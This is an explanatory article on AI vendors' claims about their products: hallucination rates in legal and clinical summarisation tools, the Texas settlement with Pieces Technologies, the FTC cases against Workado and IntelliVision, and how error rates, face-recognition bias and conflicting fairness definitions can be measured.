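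LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from these results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's tools perform, since vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw.

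In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight RAG systems of their own on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. They split each answer into single claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one. The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. On data protection law, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. A vendor could honestly advertise either figure. The second is higher because each answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among 18 would be $1-0.985^{18}$, or about 24%.

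On the civil code, the same system had an error in 8.3% of its answers. A stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, gave 16.6%, although it should have given a lower figure. The two figures cannot have been calculated on the same basis, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Invented citations have become rarer, but not steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The figure fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which are harder to check. These figures exclude citations to real cases that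 do not support the text.

### Software that checks citations

If a second program could reliably catch unsupported citations, a vendor could remove them before the lawyer saw them. Liu and colleagues built a test of such programs from 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had a known error. The researchers made most of the texts by inserting mistakes into excerpts from court briefs written before ChatGPT.

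Their best checker used GPT-5 with tools for searching legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its alarms were correct. The 41% is calculated from its F1 score, which combines these two rates and was 55.0%. A few of the alarms counted as false may have been real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the checker did find some of those.

The checker was good at spotting cases that do not exist. It caught 83.2% of the passages that misrepresented what a case said, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the checker's lack of access to court decisions and page numbers, which a company like LexisNexis would have. Such a checker could help a lawyer decide what to read first, but it could not support a promise that every remaining citation is sound, because it would miss about one misrepresentation in six.

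### Is zero possible?

Better checkers might reduce the error rate further. Mathematicians have asked whether it could ever reach zero. Their proofs on this question are valid, but each depends on assumptions that a legal research tool may not meet.

The result about birthdays in the first section builds on a 2023 proof by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The proof covers models that write from memory about facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern. Like the later proof, it assumes that falsehoods far outnumber truths and that the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that it produces each kind of statement as often as its training data would suggest.

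The proof depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20% of the facts in any further data would be new. A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its output to statements absent from its training data. Nearly all of these will be false, because false statements far outnumber true ones among them and the model cannot distinguish the two.

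The argument does not imply that a model must be wrong about facts that appear many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala give references to books and articles as an example, and a leading court case would be another. The argument also does not apply to a tool that looks facts up, or to a model that further training has made less calibrated and more willing to decline to answer.

The 2024 proof mentioned in the first section, *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, uses an argument from the theory of computation. It assumes that every model is a computer program and that each question has one correct answer, which a program could also compute. The proof numbers all the models and all the questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models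 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

This proves that for any model, one can construct a world in which it is wrong. But nobody has shown that US case law resembles such a world. Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. An assistant that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, and its customers might never notice. The theorem is therefore a reason to reject the word "never", but it doesn't show whether the error rate is one in five or one in a billion.

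The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues addresses why models guess when they could decline. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to gain

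$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

A vendor that makes its tool decline more questions to avoid wrong answers may also lose correct ones. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured this tradeoff with 5,314 questions in which a model reads part of a court opinion and picks the legal ruling for which the opinion cites an earlier case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer. Six generative models, mostly small and cheap, still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, did so in 30%. However, Jev also declined 26% of the questions that did list the correct ruling, while every generative model declined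 fewer than 8%.

Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a generative model's answer only when a model like Jev agreed with it. A vendor could add more such checks, sending more questions to a human each time. This could in principle make the error rate very low, but the vendor would still have to measure it, and customers would have to accept a tool that often declines to answer.

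### Sanctions, and what vendors promise now

According to Demir, a public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

Penalties for false citations vary widely. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware ordered two lawyers to pay $3,000 sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for filings with more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's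 *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

The same court soon dealt with a brief that a lawyer had prepared with a specialist tool. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence, had told a staff member to produce a first draft with Westlaw's CoCounsel, then worked on it for six hours. Every authority in question was real, but three quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a heavier sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

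Howe admitted that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real cases "does not absolve him", and used the Stanford study as evidence that lawyers need to understand the risks even of tools from trusted providers. In all these cases, the courts sanctioned the lawyers, who have a professional duty to verify what they file, whatever a vendor has promised.

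Rule-makers are now making lawyers' duty to check citations more explicit. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Unlike a vendor, a lawyer can keep such a commitment by reading the cases, though this uses up some of the time the tool saved.

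The vendors' wording has become softer in places. The British version of Wellen's article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, leaves "hallucination-free" out of both the title and the slogan. Writing for Westlaw in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Mike Dahn (2024) proposed the term "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. More recently, Thomson Reuters' *AI Legal Research Comparison for Small Law Firms* invites lawyers to "cite with confidence" and calls the product "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A wrong answer would not clearly contradict either phrase, because neither specifies what the tool will output.

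In *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, LexisNexis makes something closer to a process commitment, writing that it tests new features for citation accuracy and grounding in authoritative sources before releasing them. Customers could judge that claim if LexisNexis published the test questions, scoring rules and results.

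## The hallucination rate Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals

While the legal research vendors advertised tools without hallucinations, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, told hospitals that its software's rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000. The software reads a patient's electronic records, which can total 6,000 pages according to D Magazine, and writes a short summary of their condition and treatment. Doctors and nurses use these summaries when they hand over a patient to colleagues or plan a discharge, so a false statement could lead to the wrong treatment. The advertised rate is a performance commitment. Someone has to measure the actual rate to judge it, but they don't need to know whether zero errors are possible.

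### A rate that fell a hundredfold

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients within seven months. A bullet point at the top of the announcement gives the hallucination rate as "<.001", with no unit, and the text below gives the "severe hallucination rate" as less than 0.1%. The two figures agree if .001 is a fraction, but a reader who takes it for a percentage gets a rate a hundred times lower. The chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, added that the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. Pieces also wrote that it "contractually guarantees" its low rate.

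D Magazine then reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors. It left out the word "severe", which extended the claim to all errors.

By September 2024, the advertised figure was a hundredth of the previous year's 0.1%. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that the state alleged Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" that were both below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The software may have improved much since the year before, but the lower figure takes far more evidence to support.

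### The Texas settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. According to his office's press release of 18 September 2024, the investigation found that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The press release gives no corrected rate. The office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had conducted the investigation.

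The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which in Texas is a written promise that needs a district court's approval, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement did not determine whether the advertised hallucination rate was true.

Pieces' main duty, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, applies if it advertises such a metric. It must either "clearly and conspicuously disclose" what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to measure or substantiate the product's performance. Healthcare Dive adds that Pieces must tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees about the order, and submit to monitoring. The order lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end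 it after one. Pieces paid no fine, although Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

These process commitments could help a hospital that knows what to ask for. A hospital can interpret the rate "below 1 in 100,000" once it knows how many summaries Pieces checked, who checked them, and what the reviewers counted as severe.

Pieces soon accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, and that no evidence suggests the public was ever at risk. It also said that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, so Pieces had spent several years building its own.

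The objection about safety is only partly convincing, since the agreement requires warnings about harmful uses. A hospital may also check summaries less carefully if it believes that severe errors almost never happen. But Pieces was right that there was no common system, which makes Paxton's conclusion hard to assess too. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigators had received the company's supporting evidence and calculations. Neither side supported its public position with counts of the summaries checked and the severe errors found.

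### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose that doctors check $n$ randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. The calculation is the same as for the 129 browser scenarios in the second section. The highest true rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, called the upper confidence bound, follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

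Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is useful for checking advertised claims. In March 2026, for example, AINGENS (2026) announced "zero hallucinations" for a tool that answers questions about medical research, after a 75-question test. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 4%. The real uncertainty is greater because all 75 questions were about the same five publications.

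The same rule shows how much checking each of Pieces' figures would need. The hours assume that a doctor takes five minutes per summary.

| Severe error rate | Summaries to check without finding a severe error | Doctor's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% (August 2023) | 3,000 | 250 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 (the rate in the settlement) | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 (Amarasingham's goal) | 3,000,000 | 250,000 |

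One doctor working full time could check the first claim in about six weeks but would need more than 12 years to check the second. Checking the second was still possible in principle, because Pieces Technologies (2024) reported more than 5.4 million summaries by 10 September of that year, and a large team could have checked one in 18 of them. To support the third figure, Pieces would have needed three times as many summaries as it had written when Amarasingham named the goal.

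Five minutes may be far too short. In a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours. Checking only for severe errors should be quicker than labelling every error, so the real figure probably lies between the two estimates.

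Reviewers also miss errors. If they overlook half of the severe ones, finding none in 300,000 summaries shows only that the rate is below 2 in 100,000. They would have to check 600,000 summaries to support the advertised rate.

Pieces had software do most of the checking. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picks summaries at random, a second AI system compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviews the flagged ones. This makes a very large sample practical, but the rate leaves out any error that the second system fails to flag, because the physician never sees it.

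Such systems can be fairly good. *CARE* (2026) tested one on five collections of medical documents, where it flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences in the summaries and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. If Pieces' system caught 83% of severe errors, the true rate would be only about a fifth higher than the measured rate, which would hardly matter to a hospital. But to find out what share of severe errors it catches, someone would have to look for them in summaries the system did not flag. If those errors are as rare as Pieces claimed, this again means reading hundreds of thousands of summaries.

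Even if correct, the advertised rate allows for some severe errors. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe errors in the 5.4 million summaries, or about 100 in the total of more than 10 million documents that SmarterDx later reported.

A single hospital would therefore struggle to recognise a breach. Suppose it has 100,000 summaries and its staff notice every severe error. If the error rate were exactly at the advertised limit, they should expect one, but by chance they would find three or more about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time. The hospital would need to find about four severe errors to have good evidence that Pieces had broken its promise.

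### What counts as a severe hallucination

All of this arithmetic depends on everyone agreeing which errors to count. The industry had no common classification in 2024, and little has changed since. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac, Lovis and their co-authors (2026) still describe structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written summaries as limited. They propose adapting an engineering method for listing the ways a process can fail and ranking them by importance. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not combine rates from different studies, partly because the studies defined hallucination differently.

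Companies and researchers define serious errors differently. Abridge, another company whose software writes clinical notes, calls an unsupported statement "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm the patient's care if nobody corrected it, or that it has a real chance of causing substantial harm. Some researchers include any hallucination that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Their definition is broader because many errors could affect a decision but probably wouldn't. Abridge's definition depends on what "most clinicians" think, so applying it strictly would require several clinicians to judge each error.

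The rate also depends on what counts as a "hallucination". In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of 70 simulated patient records. They noted 11 cases of false or inaccurate information in the AI's summaries but labelled only one a hallucination, so a vendor could report one hallucination from this study where a hospital might count 11 errors. In the case labelled a hallucination, the AI wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

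The definition made a similar difference in the study by the University of Massachusetts and Mendel. Fox reports that GPT-4o summarised 50 detailed medical notes, and that 21 of its summaries contained incorrect information. All 50 contained information that was too general. The error rate is therefore 42% or 100%, depending on whether being too general counts as an error.

The hallucination rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes of 450 simulated consultations. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they labelled 1.47% of the sentences as hallucinated, and 44% of these hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The same errors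 look much more common when counted per note, because the notes average about 29 sentences.

| | All hallucinations | Those that could affect diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 sentences | 1.47 | 0.65 |
| Per 100 notes | 42 | 19 |

A vendor could choose any of these four figures and describe it accurately, even though the highest is about 65 times the lowest.

The attorney general's office quotes the rate as "<1 per 100,000", without a unit. In 2023 Amarasingham counted errors per summary. If the later figure was per sentence, and the summaries were as long as the notes in Asgari's study, the limit would be about 1 in 3,400 summaries. By August 2023 Pieces had written about 14 summaries for each patient, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries would affect up to 1 in 7,200 patients.

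Asgari and colleagues found many thousands of times more serious hallucinations per note than Pieces advertised per summary. This does not prove Pieces was wrong. Their study combined results from 18 experimental set-ups, and the researchers reduced major errors considerably by improving the prompts and workflow. The notes also came from conversations, whereas Pieces' software summarised written records. But the gap is wide enough to give a hospital good reason to ask Pieces for its evidence.

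A small study from a Japanese hospital suggests that more than a tiny minority of hallucinations are serious. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied Asgari's definition to discharge summaries and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the six that were pure fabrications.

Stanford University (2026) describes a trial on a hospital ward in which physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries and decided how much of the text to keep. They used some of it in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They also gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

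One physician judged that a summary could have caused moderate harm. It correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers saw no risk in the same summary. The rate of moderately harmful summaries is 1% or 0%, depending on whose judgment is used. Because this error was an omission, a "severe hallucination rate" might not include it even if it had harmed the patient.

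The physicians reported no severe harm in the 100 summaries. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised, even if these summaries were typical. A hospital trial of this size can show that a tool is useful and not extremely dangerous, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000.

### The Workado case

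In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a case about another advertised rate, this time from Workado, which sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy and, more precisely, 98.3%. Unlike the Texas attorney general, the FTC could compare the claim with published test results.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway developed the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and sold the tool mainly for checking marketing texts and other everyday writing.

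The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of text. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic texts, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

When it announced the case, the FTC compared the advertised 98% with an "accuracy rate" of 53% and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This comparison is not quite fair, because the 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, while the 98.3% is the share of all texts that it classified correctly. The comparable figure is 74.5%. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written texts, and the model must have done better than that to reach 74.5%. The FTC therefore exaggerated the gap, though Workado's claim was still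 far from the truth.

The FTC made the order final in August 2025. Under the duty of substantiation, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that Workado must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order generally lasts 20 years, four times as long as the one in Texas, and each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

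## "Zero gender or racial bias": the FTC case against IntelliVision

In December 2024, a few months before the Workado case, the FTC accused the California company IntelliVision of advertising facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". Unlike Pieces and Workado, which had advertised rates that someone could compare with a measurement, IntelliVision promised zero without specifying what it was measuring.

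### What IntelliVision claimed and what it had tested

IntelliVision sells its software to manufacturers and other large customers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home touch panel, which owners can unlock with a face scan. An error could lock out the owner or let a stranger in.

| What IntelliVision claimed | What it had, according to the FTC |
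|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | No test that supported this, and NIST results in which its error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | A place outside NIST's top 100 on one of the two main error rates |
| Training on "millions of faces" | Images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| Anti-spoofing technology that "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Tests too weak for such an unqualified claim, with no comparison between demographic groups |

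NIST tests facial recognition algorithms that developers send in, and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, yet it advertised software without racial bias until early 2024. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the 2022 algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a separate NIST test, on searching a database for a face. The complaint doesn't give IntelliVision's error rates for each group, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

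IntelliVision attributed its claimed lack of bias to its training data, advertising "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". This argument would have been weak even if the number had been right, because varied training data can make error rates more equal, but only a test can show whether it did. Altered copies of a photo can teach software to cope with a new angle or poor lighting, but they do not add people. If 500 of the 100,000 people were West African women, ten copies of every photo would still show only those 500.

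The anti-spoofing claim is an absolute commitment, and one printed photo that unlocks the panel would break it.

### Why the FTC did not have to prove bias

The complaint alleges that the claims about accuracy and training data were false or misleading. It alleges that the claims about bias and spoofing were false, misleading, or made without substantiation. The FTC could therefore win on those claims without proving that the software was biased.

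A 1984 FTC policy statement explains the doctrine. Customers assume that a company has a reasonable basis for its factual claims about a product, and they would rely on those claims less if they knew it had none. Advertising a claim without that basis is therefore unlawful in itself. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. In other cases, the evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable.

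Even a true claim can break this rule. If a company guesses that its software is equally accurate for men and women and a later test confirms it, the company still had no basis for the claim when it published the advertisement. The FTC says that bringing a case in that situation would often be inappropriate, but it does not let companies wait until someone asks for evidence before collecting it. This matters for claims about bias because a customer would need thousands of photos to check them.

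### The order and its testing requirement

The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 after the FTC invited public comments and received none. The order is dated 8 January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), and lasts at least 20 years. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order does not require it to pay anything, but each future violation can cost it up to $51,744.

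The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to spoofing unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results, the number and source of the images and of the people in them, any alterations to the images, and any demographic information it collected. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results, which makes it harder to report only the most favorable test.

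These are process commitments, and an FTC investigator can check the records. But the order does not require IntelliVision to make its software less biased. The company could sell software with very unequal error rates as long as its advertising did not mislead customers about them.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside another AI order from 2024, against the writing service Rytr. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the FTC's first such step since the White House told it to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Customers could use Rytr's tool to write fake reviews, but the FTC decided that this potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it. The FTC added that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. IntelliVision's software is not generative, but its case was about deceptive claims, so the reasoning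 in Rytr gives little ground for lifting the IntelliVision order.

### An undefined word has to be true in every reasonable sense

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for the complaint but worried that people would misread it. Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC was not deciding that software is unbiased only if its error rates are equal across race and sex. Bias might instead depend on whether the developers intended to discriminate, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups. He considers the choice between these definitions "open to philosophical and political dispute".

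Ferguson still voted against IntelliVision because it had used the word "bias" without defining it. He thought the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim. A reasonable customer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision's were unequal.

Under Ferguson's rule, a vague word is riskier for a company than a precise one, because the company needs evidence for several claims. Companies may expect the opposite, since a vague word is harder to disprove. The same reasoning could apply to a claim that a chatbot has no political bias. The FTC made a proposal on that subject in 2026.

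### How to measure bias in face matching

Face-matching software calculates a similarity score for two photos and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. A false match occurs when the software matches photos of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

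To measure bias, testers fix one threshold and calculate both error rates for each group. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), they use a single threshold because most systems cannot adjust to the person in the photo and so use a single threshold too. NIST calls a gap between groups a "demographic differential" because "bias" has different meanings in different fields.

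NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the test for false matches. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. There are two sexes, five age groups and five regions, for 50 groups in all. To measure false non-matches, NIST compares portraits with medium-quality photos of the same people taken at airports.

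The two errors tend to have different causes. False non-matches often come from poor photos, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photos, so a better camera may not eliminate them. One cause is training data with too few people from a group.

### What NIST finds now

NIST's overview, last updated in December 2025, finds that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. The differences are much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. Most algorithms produce more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young.

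The gaps can be very large. At one threshold, an Innovatrics algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a home security panel used that algorithm and threshold, a Nigerian woman over 65 would have about a 1 in 72 chance of unlocking a panel registered to another woman in that group.

Even tiny rates matter when software compares one face with a whole database. In an invented example from NIST, a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. If the software searches for a woman who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

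$$1-(1-0.00001)^{20{,}000}\approx 18\%.$$

For a man, it is about 0.8%, although the database contains four times as many men.

Algorithms differ greatly in how much their error rates vary between demographic groups. In NIST's database searches, one algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to make a mistake but explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap. Some developers have reduced these differences since NIST's first major report on them in 2019. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that disparities persisted in one-to-one results.

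Even when everyone agrees on the error rates, they can disagree about which system is fairer. NIST publishes several summary measures, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, and the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups. (The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product.) Here are two invented systems, with false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups:

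| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| System Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 3.3 |

System X looks less fair on the first measure because one group does unusually well, and System Y looks less fair on the second because one group does unusually badly. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single measure reliable enough to assess these systems. The order against IntelliVision does not name a measure, so the company has some room to choose one that makes its system look fairer.

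### Why no test can show zero difference

Suppose a company tests its software on 10,000 pairs of photos of men and 10,000 pairs of women, where both photos in a pair show the same person. The software fails to match exactly 100 pairs in each group, so the measured difference is zero. But another sample would probably give slightly different numbers. With an error rate $p$ of 1% and $n$ = 10,000 pairs per group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

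$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}\approx 0.28\text{ percentage points}.$$

The true rates could be 1.14% for women and 0.86% for men, which would mean women are locked out about a third more often. Testing four times as many pairs would halve the margin, but no finite number would reduce it to zero. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent, so the margin is wider if the same people appear in many of them.

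A test that finds no errors does not prove that two groups have the same error rate. By the rule of three, a group with no false matches in 30,000 comparisons probably has a false match rate below 1 in 10,000. Both groups could get this result even if one's true rate were ten times the other's.

A company could guarantee equal error rates by design only with a useless product, such as a panel that unlocks for every face and so has a false match rate of 100% in every group. For a useful product, a test can support a claim that the difference in error rates is below some limit, such as 0.3 percentage points between men and women on a named set of photos.

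### When definitions of fairness conflict

Ferguson's rule is even harder to satisfy for software that predicts something about people, such as whether a patient has a disease or a defendant will commit another crime, because some reasonable definitions of "unbiased" contradict each other in such cases.

This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, and both claims can be true of the same program.

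For example, suppose a clinic screens two groups of 1,000 patients each for a disease that 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B have. In both groups, the test detects 80% of the sick patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with a positive result | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
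| All positive results | 450 | 240 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 89% | 67% |

The test has the same error rates for both groups, but a positive result is less reliable in Group B, because Group B has more healthy people who can receive a false alarm.

The clinic could try to make positive results equally reliable. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is sick, $d$ the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $v$ the share of positive results that are right. These are related by

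$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot d .$$

If the clinic wants $v$ to be 89% and $d$ to be 80% in both groups, $f$ has to be 10% in Group A and 2.5% in Group B. Healthy people in Group A would then be four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in Group B.

Chouldechova used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to show that the conflict is general. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition is that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. The other two are that the average score is the same in every group among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. A score can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in each group.

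A company that advertises such software as "unbiased" without defining the term would therefore have a serious problem under Ferguson's rule. One customer could reasonably expect equal error rates and another equally reliable results. Unless one of the two exceptions applies, no evidence could substantiate both.

The proofs are correct, but their practical importance depends on how far the groups differ and how accurate the software is. If 450 people in Group B were sick instead of 200, positive results would be right 87% of the time, close to Group A's 89%. A company that promised fairness only to within five percentage points could then keep its promise. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups are nearly alike.

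Higher accuracy also reduces the conflict. With a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, positive results in the original example would be right 99.9% of the time in Group A and 99.6% in Group B. Good face-matching software can be this accurate, so the conflict hardly matters for a home security panel that mostly scans its owner. It matters much more at a stadium that checks visitors against a watchlist, because almost none of them are on it. If one visitor in 1,000 from one group is on the list and one in 10,000 from another, the same error rates would make alarms right about 50% of the time for the first group and 9% for the second.

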